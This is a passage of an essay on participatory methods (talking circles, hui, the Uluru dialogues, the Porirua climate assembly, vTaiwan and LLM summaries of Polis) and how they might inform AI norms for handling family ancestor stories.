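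The first group in a sequence could take 3,600 yen (option A) or 2,700 yen (option B). If it took option A, both amounts fell by 900 yen for every later group. If it took option B, the next group faced the same choice. A whiteboard showed what the earlier groups had chosen. If the first four groups all chose option A, it would pay the fifth group nothing.

In 35 of the 60 groups, one member drew a card telling her to negotiate on behalf of the groups that would follow. Her own pay still came from her group's money, so she would earn less if she succeeded. Of the 35 groups with such a representative, 21 (60 per cent) chose option B, compared with 7 of the 25 groups without one (28 per cent).

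The representatives appear to have persuaded the other members of their groups. By the end of the discussion, 54 per cent of those members favoured option B, compared with 28 per cent of people in groups without a representative. Groups with a representative also talked for longer, nearly six minutes on average compared with three and a half. Since all the groups talked face to face, the result suggests that talking in person does not by itself make people consider those who are absent. The representative made the most difference in groups where at least one member had scored as less generous on a separate test. When all three members were generous, about half the groups chose option B with or without a representative.

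There are reasons for caution. Groups could see what earlier groups in their sequence had chosen, so the 60 decisions were not independent. Kamijo and his co-authors also acknowledge that Japanese students might have wanted to please the professors who instructed them. The "future generation" was a set of students in a waiting room who would collect their money the same day, so they were more like relatives who had not yet arrived at a hui than people not yet born. Everyone also knew that these students wanted more money.

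Timilsina, Nakagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Imaginary future generations*, trace the idea to the Great Law of Peace of the Iroquois Confederacy, which they quote as requiring every deliberation to consider the seventh generation from now. Tatsuyoshi Saijo, one of the experimenters, gives a slightly different account on the page for Kyoto University of Advanced Science's *Future Design Research Center (FDRC)*. He says somebody at a dinner in Massachusetts in 2012 pointed out that his work left out people of the future. He proposed a representative for them on the spot, and another guest then told him about the Iroquois. Whatever the idea's origin, the student who drew the card had no kinship with the people she spoke for, and nobody would ask her afterwards how well she had represented them.

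### Later studies

Timilsina and colleagues reanalysed the recordings of the same experiment and found that groups also made more sustainable choices when someone volunteered to open the discussion from a neutral standpoint, which seemed to bring out a wider variety of ideas. The keeper who opens a talking circle has a similar job. But because these "icebreakers" were not assigned, the groups that had one may have differed in other ways. The reanalysis also does not confirm the original result with new people.

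The game had less encouraging results in urban and rural Bangladesh (Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo, 2017, *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and the degree of capitalism in societies*). The representative did not help in the urban groups. Rural people chose the sustainable option much more often than urban people, and many of them were generous to others in general. The researchers attribute the difference to capitalism, although cities and villages differ in many other ways. A representative may therefore have the least effect on people who give little thought to later generations, even though one would be most useful among them.

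In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) found that people who made the choice alone still made more sustainable decisions when they imagined the position of future generations. Because this needs no conversation, organisers using Polis or surveys could ask participants to imagine living sixty years from now before they respond. The effect might differ by gender, however. Anthropocene's *Climate scientists experiment with connecting people in the present with people in* (2024) reports on a study in which thinking about future generations increased people's willingness to make sacrifices for them, but not among men.

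Katsuki and Hizen provide the closest comparison between a spokesperson and a proxy vote. They used the same game but gave one of the three members a second vote, and the sustainable option gained only slightly. *Proxy Voting for Future Generations* also summarises their work. It is plausible, then, that arguing for absent people has more effect than voting for them, though nobody ran the two versions side by side.

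Most of this evidence comes from one network of researchers. Saijo co-authored the original experiment, the re-analysis, the Bangladesh study and the one-person version. *When money is not enough* (2026) notes that there is still little causal evidence on whether concern for future generations changes behaviour. The original groups also had only three members, including the representative. In a hui of 200 people, one speaker for the unborn would have a much smaller share of the discussion, unless her standing made others listen.

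### Who speaks for the story's descendants

Suppose the family in the ancestor story meets to decide what an AI assistant may do, and asks the niece to speak for relatives who are not yet born. Her task is harder than the student's because she doesn't know what they would want. They might want the story to stay within the family so that hearing it still means something, or they might live in a city where nobody tells it any more and be glad that an assistant could. The family could ask two people to argue one position each, so that the choice does not depend on one person's guess.

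An older relative could report what the ancestors said about who may tell the story, and others who had also heard the ancestors could correct her. The mana whenua, or in Australia the people responsible for that Country, could speak for the spring. Someone can ring the cousins and ask them, so nobody needs to play their part.

Not knowing what the descendants will want is a reason to choose a rule they can reverse. If the assistant sends people to the family, a later generation can still allow it to tell the story, but if it tells the story for thirty years, copies will have spread too widely for anyone to withdraw them. Keeping quiet can also be irreversible, because the last person who knows the story may die without passing it on. The family could guard against this by recording the story and keeping the recording themselves.

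A Polis conversation could then test whether a wider public would accept the statement "The AI should send people to the family, and check with the family again every ten years." If most participants agreed, the company would learn that its users were unlikely to object, but not whether the niece had judged her descendants correctly. Some of those descendants might be old enough to answer that themselves by the second review.

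## Whether circle methods can serve large populations

An obvious objection to circle methods is that they cannot serve large populations. A family can meet to decide who may tell its story, but an AI company has to write rules that cover the stories of thousands of communities.

A method can grow by including more people, working in more places or binding more of those affected. These don't always go together. Three judges in one room can bind a whole country, for example, and campaigners can collect a million signatures in a hundred towns without binding anybody.

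### Five minutes each

If 1,000 people each speak for five minutes in one circle, the meeting takes about 83 hours. Fifty circles of 20 people, all meeting at once, take 100 minutes, but each person hears only 19 others, and someone has to combine the results of all fifty circles.

Suppose people meet in circles of 20, and each circle sends one delegate to a circle in the next tier. Three tiers include 8,000 people, and nobody spends more than five hours in meetings. Each further tier multiplies the number of people by 20 and adds 100 minutes. Seven tiers could include 1.28 billion people, and even those who reached the top would spend less than 12 hours in meetings.

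Time is therefore a weaker objection than it seems. A more serious one is that much of what people say may be lost as delegates pass it up. With three tiers, about 90 per cent of the 8,000 reach the top circle only through two delegates, one from their own circle and one from the circle above. Each person at the top has five minutes to speak for 400 people, or three-quarters of a second per person. If every delegate conveyed 80 per cent of what mattered, 64 per cent would remain after two handovers, and 26 per cent after the six handovers in a seven-tier system.

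Small minorities could lose the most. In the invented Polis conversation about published stories, 30 of the 1,000 voters were Indigenous. If organisers assigned them all to fifty circles at random, about 27 circles would have no Indigenous member. If each circle then chose its delegate by lot, one or two of the fifty delegates would probably be Indigenous. The woman whose family story ended up on the museum's website might persuade the other 19 people in her circle, but most circles would never hear her argument unless a delegate repeated it well.

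### Relatives as delegates

The traditional Māori route from whānau to hapū to iwi also had three tiers, but the delegates were relatives. According to Smith and colleagues, a whānau might have a hundred or more members and a hapū a few hundred. An iwi could have from a few hundred to many thousands.

A delegate from a circle of strangers could misreport their views and never see them again, whereas a whānau leader lived and worked with the people he spoke for and needed their continued support. They would soon find out if he had conceded their position and could correct him, although kinship can't guarantee an accurate report.

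The system did not extend beyond individual iwi. Smith and colleagues count about 50 politically autonomous iwi before colonisation, and uniting them required a new institution. In 1858, as settlers took over more land, iwi began the Kīngitanga, or King movement, and appointed a Māori King to represent them together as an equal of the British Crown.

An AI company could ask iwi to discuss a rule about ancestor stories through their existing structures. Its other users have no comparable structures for sending delegates, so the company would have to rely on bodies such as unions, churches or patient groups, whose members may barely know the people who represent them.

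### Agreement across the fire

The Haudenosaunee, whom outsiders often call the Iroquois, have a procedure for reaching consensus among their nations. The Mohawk, Oneida, Onondaga, Cayuga and Seneca formed the original confederacy, and the Tuscarora joined later. According to the Haudenosaunee Confederacy's *Confederacy Structure*, 50 chiefs represent the clans of all the nations in a Grand Council. Clan Mothers choose the chiefs, and each nation handles its internal affairs in its own council.

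Many matters never reach the Grand Council. According to the newspaper Indian Time (2010), the Onondaga hear an issue first and may send it back to a single nation to settle. They would probably send a question about one family's ancestor story back to that family's nation, while a rule for how an AI assistant treats the stories of every nation might justify a full council.

In council, the chiefs of each nation sit in their own circle and must agree unanimously. Indian Time's *A Continuation of the Great Law of Peace* (2010) describes how the Mohawk and Seneca, known as Elder Brothers, must reach consensus before they put a matter "across the fire" to the Oneida and Cayuga, the Younger Brothers. The Younger Brothers deliberate and report back to the Mohawk, who tell the Onondaga, or Firekeepers, the outcome. If the two sides agree, the Firekeepers confirm the decision. Under the English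 text of the Great Law in the University of Groningen's *The Constitution of the Iroquois Nations around 1500*, the Firekeepers decide as they see fit if the two sides disagree. Two ceremonial leaders then confirm the result.

The Haudenosaunee procedure therefore combines consensus within each nation with a final judge between them. Another copy of the text, Harvard's *The Great Binding Law, Gayanashagowa*, limits the judge's power when certain Firekeepers are absent. The others may then open and close the council but decide only minor matters.

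Before replying, a Haudenosaunee speaker repeats what he has heard from the other side, according to the Pluralism Project's *Haudenosaunee Iroquois Religion and Politics*. This takes longer than an ordinary debate, but it lets people notice immediately if someone has misunderstood them. Organisers of tiered circles could use the same practice whenever one circle passes its views to the next.

Dissent can still be uncomfortable. The newspaper Two Row Times (2015) reported that some people at a monthly chiefs' council had insinuated that a Cayuga chief and a stand-in for an Onondaga chief lacked a "Good Mind" because they had asked questions. Someone held a tobacco ceremony for the Good Mind at the next meeting. The newspaper sided with the two men and described them as calm and respectful, so others may remember the events differently.

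The Haudenosaunee Grand Council's decisions can bind several nations because those nations accepted the Great Law before any particular dispute arose. If an AI company chose fifty chiefs, they could follow the same order of speaking, but no nation would have agreed beforehand to uphold their decisions.

### The 252 hui of Matike Mai

Another way to reach more people is to hold the same discussion many times. In 2010, a national forum of iwi leaders set up a working group called Matike Mai Aotearoa to develop a constitution for New Zealand based on tikanga and the country's founding agreements. The group's chair, Margaret Mutu, and its convenor, Moana Jackson, facilitated 252 hui between 2012 and 2015, and a youth group held another 70 discussions. Matike Mai Aotearoa's *He Whakaaro Here Whakaumu Mō Aotearoa* (2016) describes the process.

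Because Mutu and Jackson led all these hui, they could compare what people had said in different places, but people at one hui did not have to settle their differences with people at another. The working group's secretary, with some help, transcribed the discussions the group attended. The group synthesised the views from the hui, written submissions and interviews into a set of values and six possible models of government. Most of the models gave iwi and hapū their own assembly, kept Parliament for the Crown, and let the two make some decisions together.

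The group did not claim that the hui had chosen any of the six, and said later discussion might produce a different one. Its terms of reference had also ruled out asking how the Treaty of Waitangi might fit into the existing system of government, and the report gives little space to the Crown's claim that Māori had ceded sovereignty. A shared starting point probably made it easier for participants to agree on values, but those values still had to persuade people who started from different assumptions.

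That has taken a long time. The group recommended holding a Māori constitutional convention in 2021, which went ahead, and suggested aiming for some form of constitutional change by 2040. Carwyn Jones, a Māori legal scholar, writes in The Spinoff's *A decade of Matike Mai Aotearoa* (2026) that Māori communities still need to discuss the idea more before wider local conversations begin. In Te Ao Māori News' *Hawaiki Hou* (2025), Mutu gave some ironic credit to David Seymour, the politician behind a bill to redefine the principles of the Treaty, which many Māori opposed. She said his bill had spread across the country a conversation "that we had difficulty with", so it apparently reached people whom the 252 hui had not.

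### Twelve thousand people at Tūrangawaewae

On 20 January 2024, the Māori King, Tuheitia, held a national hui at Tūrangawaewae Marae to discuss how Māori should respond to a new coalition government. The hosts had catered for 7,000 people, and an estimated 12,000 came. In *Mihingarangi Forbes on the historic hui at Ngaaruawaahia*, the journalist Forbes (2024) reports that people filled every corner until the main gates had to close, and thousands more watched on screens outside.

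If everyone had spoken for one minute, the hui would have lasted 200 hours. Instead, most people listened to panels on subjects such as health and the Treaty, some of which Forbes chaired. A few people spoke unannounced during the formalities. The health panel revived an almost century-old proposal for a Māori hospital. The King ended his speech by telling the crowd that the best protest was to "be Māori". Nobody asked the crowd to decide anything at the hui.

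That may have been enough for many of them. Forbes reports that many who came had no connection to their iwi, or knew little about it, but had felt a strong pull to be there. Someone the authorities had cut off from her family might find such a crowd easier to join than a yarn. But she would have less chance to speak, and people might not notice if she disagreed.

A smaller hui later that year, at Ōmāhu Marae near Hastings, allowed more disagreement. Hundreds of people discussed how Māori might organise themselves separately from the Crown. RNZ reported that one iwi leader proposed a Māori parliament with two houses, modelled on one that first sat in 1892, and another proposed a federation of tribes. The lawyer Annette Sykes objected that both plans were too similar to Western models. Participants did not choose between the plans, but the chair of the host iwi said he was confident people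 would eventually join some kind of alliance.

### From twelve dialogues to Uluru

The Uluru process in Australia went further towards a decision by combining repeated meetings with delegation. In December 2015, the prime minister and the leader of the opposition set up a Referendum Council of 14 Indigenous and non-Indigenous members. According to The Conversation's *Response to Referendum Council report suggests a narrow path forward*, the council was to advise on whether and how the constitution should recognise Indigenous Australians. *From the Uluru Statement to the Voice Referendum* (Dahl, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Dahl interviewed 73 Indigenous people, 43 of whom had attended the final convention.

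The Council's Indigenous members led the design. They planned 32 regional dialogues but had money for only 12. After a trial in Melbourne, they lengthened the programme from two days to two and a half because people needed to air grievances before discussing reforms. The organisers based the format partly on local constitutional conventions from the 1990s, so the process is better evidence about Indigenous-led, in-person discussion than about yarning in particular.

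Each dialogue had places for 100 people: 60 from traditional owner groups, 20 from Aboriginal community organisations and 20 chosen as individuals. Megan Davis, a Council member, explained that some people thought the way an earlier elected body made decisions neglected the authority of Elders. She also said the organisers had kept out some prominent leaders, whom they considered too cynical, and lawyers, who tended to take over. Some attended anyway. Lidia Thorpe, now a senator, criticised the invitations for favouring established organisations over people at the grassroots.

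Participants watched films about the history of Indigenous campaigns, discussed reform options in five working groups and checked a draft record of the meeting. They then chose up to ten delegates for the national convention, usually by secret ballot. At Ross River in central Australia, interpreters worked in Arrernte, Warlpiri and Pitjantjatjara.

The participants rejected a symbolic statement of recognition, although it was popular with politicians and the public. They most supported treaties and a "Voice", a body that would represent Indigenous people to Parliament. Truth-telling about colonial history was not among the official options, but the Council reported that every dialogue supported it. However, participants worked within limits. At the Hobart dialogue, somebody advised them to keep their ideas "smart" because the proposals had to get through Parliament, according to a record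 released by the National Indigenous Australians Agency (NIAA). Rodney Gibbins, who co-chaired that dialogue, told Dahl that he felt "dictated to" from the start.

The Council estimated that 1,200 people took part. Dahl counted the people in published group photographs and found an average of 62 to 65 per dialogue, which would make the total fewer than 800, though some participants may have missed the photograph. Indigenous people make up a little over 3 per cent of Australia's population, so between one in 700 and one in 1,100 Indigenous people attended.

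### The walk-out and the Statement

About 250 people met for the national convention at Yulara, near Uluru, from 23 to 26 May 2017. One document lists 201 of them as delegates. The dialogues had elected up to 123 of these, and most of the others were delegates because they had chaired or facilitated a dialogue. At least 20 more people came uninvited. After a dispute, the organisers let them into the main room but asked them not to speak, so a delegate, Gwenda Stanley, exchanged written notes with them and spoke on their behalf.

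On the third afternoon, a group walked out. The people Dahl interviewed disagreed about its size, but most often mentioned seven delegates and 20 to 30 others. The group objected that Council members controlled the discussion and favoured the Voice over sovereignty and treaties. Other delegates thought the protest had broken the protocols of the Aṉangu, the traditional owners of Uluru. Some of the group later returned. Thorpe, who did not return, said people had threatened her and another woman and told them they could not go back to their hotel.

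That evening, about fifteen people began drafting a one-page statement, and some left as the work went on past midnight. Davis read it aloud the next morning. Many in the room wept and gave it a standing ovation, then endorsed it by a show of hands. One delegate remembered that nobody voted against it. The agenda allowed two hours for discussion, but another delegate thought the decision took no more than 20 minutes.

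In the Uluru Statement from the Heart, the delegates asked for a constitutionally protected Voice and a commission to oversee agreement-making and truth-telling. Dahl estimates that about 90 per cent of the people present and about 97 per cent of those officially invited supported it. Few political meetings of this size reach such agreement, especially among people from many nations with long-standing disputes. Several delegates attributed the agreement to cultural habits of listening and compromise. One recalled a heated debate that calmed after a man with cultural authority explained in Luritja what sovereignty meant to him.

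Some supporters consented without enthusiasm. Ross Williams signed although he felt he had no say in "any one of these single words". Samuel Aniba, a Torres Strait Islander, signed partly out of respect, as a visitor to other people's Country, and had mixed feelings when he got home. Gibbins thought the delegates had been carried away.

The excitement also hid an ambiguity about the Voice's powers. Several signatories later said they had not understood the Voice to be merely advisory, as it became in the Council's final report. The delegates had elected a working group to take the Statement forward, but its members fell out, and its government funding ended within weeks. A standing body like the Haudenosaunee council can return to an unclear decision, but most of the people at Yulara never met as a group again.

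### The 2023 referendum

The Referendum Council believed that other Australians would accept the proposal. APO's *Referendum Council* page quotes it describing its recommendations as "modest, reasonable, unifying" and capable of winning enough support. Its telephone and online surveys of the wider public had found support for every option. The government still rejected the Voice in October 2017, and the proposal went to a referendum only after a change of government.

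The Voice proposal needed a national majority and a majority in at least four of the six states. On 14 October 2023, 39.94 per cent of voters supported it, and it failed in seven of the eight states and territories.

The defeat shows that a near-consensus among 250 people did not persuade the country, but it is poor evidence that a different consultation would have done better. The vote came six years after the convention, the main opposition party campaigned against the Voice, and many No voters said in a survey that the change seemed too risky or that it might divide Australians. Only 8 of Australia's 45 referendums have passed, and since 1946 none has passed without support from both main parties. According to a poll that Dahl mentions, 12 per cent of Australians had read the Statement.

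Indigenous people who had not attended seem to have found the agreement more convincing. Polling teams in remote communities, many with Indigenous majorities, recorded average Yes votes of 70 to 80 per cent. In national polls before the referendum, Indigenous support ranged from 57 to 83 per cent. Many of these voters knew participants or had similar experiences of government, but the figures can't show how much either affected their votes.

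Meeting Indigenous people in person might have changed other voters' minds, as sharing a discussion group with them did at the 2001 forum in Canberra. But giving all 17.7 million registered voters that experience in groups of fifteen would have required about 1.2 million groups, and Australia had too few Indigenous people to place even one in each.

Several states also began their own processes in response to the Statement, and in September 2025 Victoria's government introduced the state's first treaty to its parliament. But Queensland repealed its treaty legislation after a change of government. So even when people who were not at the original meetings accept an agreement, others may later undo it.

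Users' reactions might be the equivalent of the referendum for an AI norm. Suppose delegates from many communities agreed that an assistant should refer people to a family instead of retelling that family's ancestor story. Users who had never heard the reasons might see only an assistant refusing to answer a harmless question. The company would need to explain the rule to them, and it could lose some of them to a rival whose assistant told the story.

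### Circles across languages and countries

Circle methods can work at a large scale, though people seem to give up some direct exchange as the numbers grow. Matike Mai held hundreds of hui, the Uluru process produced a text that nearly all its delegates supported, and the Haudenosaunee have a way for separate nations to decide together. But most people at Tūrangawaewae listened rather than spoke, and at Uluru a group of about fifteen wrote the text. A Polis conversation can include more than 33,000 people without choosing delegates, but they don't hear one another either.

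Where decisions were binding in these cases, it was because people had already accepted the rules behind them, not because many people took part. The 12,000 people at Tūrangawaewae had no such rules for making a joint decision. A developer that wanted a binding result would therefore have to promise beforehand to follow it, however many circles it paid for.

None of these cases concerned AI norms, and nobody appears to have linked circles in several countries to write such norms. OpenAI's 2025 survey covered 19 countries, but its participants had to read English. Circles could meet in any language, but their delegates would then have difficulty talking to one another. If an interpreter repeats every turn in a second language, a circle of 20 takes 200 minutes instead of 100. With four languages, it takes almost seven hours. Simultaneous interpreting is faster, but a translation of what the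 man said in Luritja would not have conveyed his standing among the people who heard him.

It is also unclear who could convene such circles. Iwi leaders started Matike Mai, and the King called people to Tūrangawaewae, but no one has comparable authority over a chatbot's users. If the company issued the invitations, people would have reason to distrust it, much as some delegates distrusted a government-appointed council. Speed is also a problem, since Matike Mai's hui took about four years, roughly as long as ChatGPT has been available to the public.

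In a small first trial, families or communities in three or four countries could each hold a circle about ancestor stories, in their own language and under their own protocols, and send two delegates to a joint meeting. The delegates would take any draft back to their circles before the company adopted it. The Uluru convention skipped this step and published the Statement on the morning it was read out. If the circles no longer recognised their own position in the draft, the organisers would know that even one handover to delegates had lost too much.

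## Processes that combine assemblies with wider public input

An AI company that wanted both long discussion and wide public input could combine methods. It could hold a meeting before or after a vote, or have two groups deliberate separately and then bring them together. The Porirua Assembly on Climate took the last approach in 2025, in a city just north of Wellington. It tests whether an iwi and its neighbours can share authority over a set of recommendations, but because its subject was climate change, it does not test whether such a body could write good AI norms.

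### How Porirua came to have two groups

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, usually picked by lot to resemble the local population, who hear evidence and then make recommendations. When campaigners proposed one on climate for New Zealand in 2019, the Māori journalist Nadine Anne Hura objected that the term "citizens' assembly" overlooks whānau, hapū and iwi, as Beausoleil recounts in *Decolonizing Deliberation*. Hura also doubted that matching the country's current makeup was fair when colonisation had decimated the Indigenous population.

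The People Speak, a mostly Pākehā group of volunteers formed at the same conference, wanted an assembly consistent with Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the Māori text of the 1840 treaty between Māori leaders and the British Crown. They first planned a national assembly, then a regional one, but the Wellington region covers the territory of six iwi and they made little progress. In early 2021 Helmut Modlik, chief executive of Ngāti Toa's tribal authority, invited them to work in Porirua, where Ngāti Toa are the only iwi, which settled who the mana whenua were. A company asking about ancestor stories across a whole country would have to determine this separately for each place.

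Ngāti Toa's leaders proposed two groups, one of their own people meeting under their own protocols and one drawn by lot from the whole city. Both would consider the same question and then meet to find shared recommendations. This model followed Matike Mai's proposals for the national constitution. With two groups, the city's non-Māori majority could not outvote Ngāti Toa on matters within the iwi's own authority.

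A Māori leader nearly gave up on the project when the volunteers kept planning an in-person meeting during a COVID surge, even after the leader had raised the risk to Māori communities. A Ngāti Toa leader thought there was "too much talking" in the planning meetings because everybody politely gave everybody else a turn. On the marae, this leader could not assume a right to speak. The equal turns that make a talking circle fair may therefore seem odd to people from another Indigenous tradition. Beausoleil was the project's invited evaluator and published with Ngāti Toa's approval, which gave her unusual access but makes her less independent than an outside critic.

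### Fifty residents and four Saturdays

Ngāti Toa delivered more than 11,000 flyers, and over 600 people registered, according to the regional council's *Climate Committee 27 March 2025 Order Paper* (Greater Wellington, 2025). The organisers drew about 50 of the registrants by lot, in proportions that matched the city's population. Glensor (2025), who co-chaired The People Speak, says in *Porirua Te Tiriti Citizens' Assembly a first* that about 20 per cent were Māori and another 20 per cent were Pasifika (people with Pacific Island heritage).

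Participants had to be at least 15. Ngāti Toa's recruitment page, *How do we connect and respond as our climate changes?*, listed a payment of $400 for the four days, food, and possible help with childcare and transport. Selecting by lot could correct an imbalance of age or ethnicity, but everyone in the draw had volunteered, so it probably included few people with no interest in climate change.

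Ngāti Toa convened the other group. The NZ Herald reported that this group had 50 members and that the other 50 participants were Pākehā, which does not match Glensor's figures.

The two groups met in neighbouring rooms at Pātaka Museum in February and March. On the first Saturday, members of the community group spent much of their time getting to know one another and agreeing on how to talk and make decisions. The mana whenua group went straight to climate change, presumably because its members already had relationships and protocols. After lunch the community group took a bus tour of the city, on which Ngāti Toa speakers explained the history of particular sites and a council adviser described how rising seas might affect them.

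The Assembly devoted much of its second Saturday to young people. *Nevertheless, we persisted* (Twyford, Pene and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate gathering that Twyford and colleagues had organised for 45 students from nine schools. They began with what the students already knew and felt, and brought in local artists instead of teaching the basics of greenhouse gases. About 20 students came to the Assembly to sing, read poems and make speeches. The students then joined the adults at their tables, with what Twyford and colleagues call mixed results.

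The students told the Assembly that they would rather be heard as a collective than have individuals represent them on boards. The final recommendations asked for a youth council with two seats on the city council, which any youth council member could fill. This partly meets the students' preference, though individuals would still sit on a board. Twyford and colleagues believe the recommendations would not have focused on young people without the students' involvement. They are judging their own work, but the students did give the adults something specific to respond to.

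On the last Saturday the two groups met to combine their findings. People from both groups spoke warmly about how easily they had worked together, according to Glensor's account in *In Porirua, democracy's innovators deliver on their promises* (IDEA Charitable Trust, 2025).

### The 80 per cent rule

Murphy reports in *Porirua Citizens’ Assembly delivers* that the Assembly required at least 80 per cent approval for any proposal and reached 100 per cent. He does not say whether each group had to reach 80 per cent separately, which could matter a great deal.

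If each group had 50 members and everyone voted together, a proposal would need 80 of the 100 votes. All 50 community members and 30 of the mana whenua group could then pass it even if the other 20, or 40 per cent of that group, voted against it. If each group had to reach 80 per cent separately, 11 objectors in either group could block it. This second rule would work rather like group-aware consensus in Polis, except that the organisers would define the groups before the vote, so an Indigenous minority would not depend on the software to identify it as a group.

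Because approval was unanimous, either version would have produced the same result, so Porirua did not show what happens when the two groups disagree. The content may have made agreement easier. Glensor says the recommendations did not focus on many specific technical issues, though they supported measures such as planting native forest, free or subsidised rubbish bags and better public transport. It would be harder to get everyone to approve a rule about whether an AI assistant may retell a particular family's story.

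Neither Glensor nor the regional council mentions Polis or any other online opinion platform in describing the Assembly. Residents who were not selected could have some influence through the students' gathering or the Porirua Community Leaders Forum. The Forum, an open group that Ngāti Toa hosts, oversaw the Assembly. The organisers also held an online meeting of nearly 100 people in 2022 to discuss the plans. So Porirua combined two kinds of assembly but did not put their ideas to a mass vote.

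### What the councils did with the recommendations

Before the Assembly met, the regional council promised to discuss the Assembly's recommendations within three months of receiving them, then say publicly which it would adopt, amend or decline, with a reason for each. Porirua City Council also promised a response. Participants could hold the councils to these promises, while the Americans who voted on AI norms in 2023 had no such commitments to rely on.

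The organisers handed over the recommendations at an event in mid-April 2025. Regional councillors discussed them at a workshop on 5 August, more than three months later. Participants had refined the list in the meantime, however, and the council may have counted the time from a later date. Greater Wellington's *Unconfirmed Public minutes of the Council meeting on 21 August 2025* (2025) record that Glensor and another organiser spoke at the meeting where the council considered the response.

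Greater Wellington council's chair and acting chief executive replied a week later in *Porirua Citizens Assembly on Climate recommendations* (2025). They supported all six overarching recommendations and attached a table of programmes that already matched them. They also named four further opportunities that the next council could consider in its plan for 2027 to 2037, including better engagement with young people and work on renewable energy with mana whenua.

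The answer was prompt and courteous but less exact than promised. For example, the Assembly's youth recommendation included a request for support for a campaign to lower the voting age to 16. The table lists work in schools and a web platform about transport, but gives no decision on the campaign. An AI company could answer the same way, by supporting "respect for communities' stories" and listing things it already does.

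The Assembly wanted Porirua City Council to fund the youth council, so the city council's answer matters more for that proposal. The city council reported in June that the mayor had attended an Assembly meeting, but a formal reply from the city is harder to find. Twyford and colleagues thought it was too early to say whether the Assembly had influenced policy.

Another New Zealand assembly, of about 40 people in Tairāwhiti, had a clearer effect. The University of Auckland's *Researchers help Tairāwhiti lift its voices* (2025) reports that an advisory group put many of the assembly's calls for action into a business case for land at risk of slips, and that Gisborne District Council endorsed the business case that October. Officials were already preparing a decision, so they could use the recommendations.

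### Two objections from opposite directions

Edlin (2025) objects in *Co-Governance is being promoted by a tribal leader in Porirua* that nobody elected the Assembly. He also asks how the organisers chose each group and treats the even split as a form of co-governance. The piece appeared on a blog hostile to power-sharing with Māori.

The newspaper article he quotes partly answers him by explaining that the organisers chose the residents at random, taking the city's make-up into account. His question about the mana whenua group is better. Twyford and colleagues say only that Ngāti Toa's group was "organised more relationally" than by lot. An iwi may not have to explain to outsiders how it chooses its own people, but members of Ngāti Toa who were not invited might want an explanation.

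The even split also gave Māori a much larger share of the places than their share of the population. With 50 mana whenua and about 10 Māori in the community group, roughly 60 of the 100 participants would have been Māori, compared with 22 per cent of the city's population in the 2018 census. The IDEA Charitable Trust (2025), in *The new frontier of democracy?*, acknowledged before the first Saturday that a sample matching the population can conflict with equal power-sharing. The organisers relied on a sample for one group and on the authority of mana whenua for the other. People who accept that the treaty recognised two spheres of authority will find this reasonable, but better sampling would not persuade those who think all authority should come from equal individual votes.

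Modlik told NZ Herald that he preferred an assembly because it was "explicitly deliberative", whereas government was adversarial. That is a reason to expect better discussion, but residents still could not vote anyone out. The stronger answer to the lack of elections is that the Assembly could only make recommendations, and elected councillors kept the power to decide.

People who want more Māori authority worry that a citizens' assembly remains a European form even when Māori help to run it. Wellington held one in 2023 with 42 people in a single group. Māori facilitator Tihou Weepu used creation stories to explain the work, and participants held up an open palm when they understood and a closed one when they did not. In Boffa Miskell's *Bi-cultural facilitation* (2024), his co-facilitator concludes that their approach helped but did not resolve the problem. Wellington City Council's *Citizens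 assembly evaluation* likewise found that the process could have integrated the treaty more fundamentally. Porirua went further by giving mana whenua their own meeting, but the result was unanimous, so it is hard to tell how much power this gave them.

### vTaiwan and the limits of a good sequence

vTaiwan put the mass vote first. Volunteers from g0v, a Taiwanese civic technology community, developed it with government support after protesters occupied the parliament in 2014. In the Uber case, once people had voted on Polis, the organisers took the statements with broad support to a live-streamed meeting, where representatives of Uber, the taxi trade and the government had to respond to them in public. If Uber had merely received a report, it could have ignored the shared demand for insurance more easily. Officials drafted the rules afterwards.

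The public agreement about insurance did not end the dispute over licences. Uber suspended its service in Taiwan in February 2017, after the government raised the fines for unlicensed operators, and returned two months later in partnership with car-rental companies. The government restricted that arrangement in 2019, and Uber moved towards working with licensed taxis.

vTaiwan itself also lost momentum. No law required ministries to bring it their problems or follow the results, and they used it much less after its early years. Volunteers kept it going, and in 2023 they worked with Chatham House, a British policy institute, on a project about public input to AI that OpenAI funded. So vTaiwan has some experience with AI as a subject, but its best-known result still concerns taxis.

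### Software that summarises what people said

Someone has to turn hundreds of statements, or hours of talk, into a document that officials will read. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) estimate that a successful Polis conversation needs dozens of hours of human analysis. They tested whether Anthropic's Claude could do some of this work, using votes and statements from Bowling Green in 2018.

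Claude sorted the statements into topics, and the results matched what the researchers expected. But it placed "marginalized groups" under safety, health and environment, a category that also included law enforcement and animal control. A resident who had written about discrimination might have looked for that topic under public policy. The researchers wanted people to be able to correct such labels.

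In another test, Claude summarised a small set of statements using the total votes for and against each one. It reported "general agreement on issues around traffic", among other subjects, without saying what residents had agreed to do about traffic. Because Claude received only the totals, it could not identify a small group that had voted against the majority. If the thirty Indigenous voters in the invented conversation about published stories had rejected a popular norm, a summary like this would probably still report general agreement.

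For long conversations, Small and colleagues suggest that organisers might filter out weaker statements before summarising, partly by how many people voted "pass" or "unsure". This risks removing a good statement because most voters didn't know a term it used. Recent models can read far more text at once than models from 2023, so organisers now have less need to filter.

The software is now in wider use. Bowling Green held a second, larger Polis conversation in 2025, with nearly 8,000 participants, and Google's Jigsaw unit used the company's Gemini models to organise and summarise the results. Cortico, an American non-profit, records small-group conversations and uses software to help people find themes in the recordings. It links the themes to clips of the speakers, so listeners can check a summary against someone's voice. Audio clips still leave out facial expressions, such as DA's grimace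 at the media trust's hui when SK mentioned his absence again.

Small and colleagues propose that summaries cite particular statements and that participants evaluate the model's work. Both would help, but a majority can still approve a summary that leaves out a minority's objection. If the summary left out an objection held by thirty of 1,000 voters, and everyone else approved it, it would have 97 per cent support. Organisers should therefore ask the people who objected whether they can find their objection in the summary.

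### A possible design for the ancestor story

The following design is an untested illustration. Suppose an AI company wants a general norm for how its assistant should handle ancestor stories it finds online. Before consulting anyone, the company announces who will decide and when, and promises a written reason for every proposal it declines.

First, three communities each hold a yarn, talking circle or hui under their own protocols. They have authority over how to frame the issue and they keep any recordings. They might decide that the main problem is how museums obtained the stories. Each then writes a few short statements without revealing the story itself:

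- "The AI should send people to the family instead of telling the story."
- "A story on a museum's website is not proof that the family agreed."
- "The AI should help relatives who grew up elsewhere find their family."

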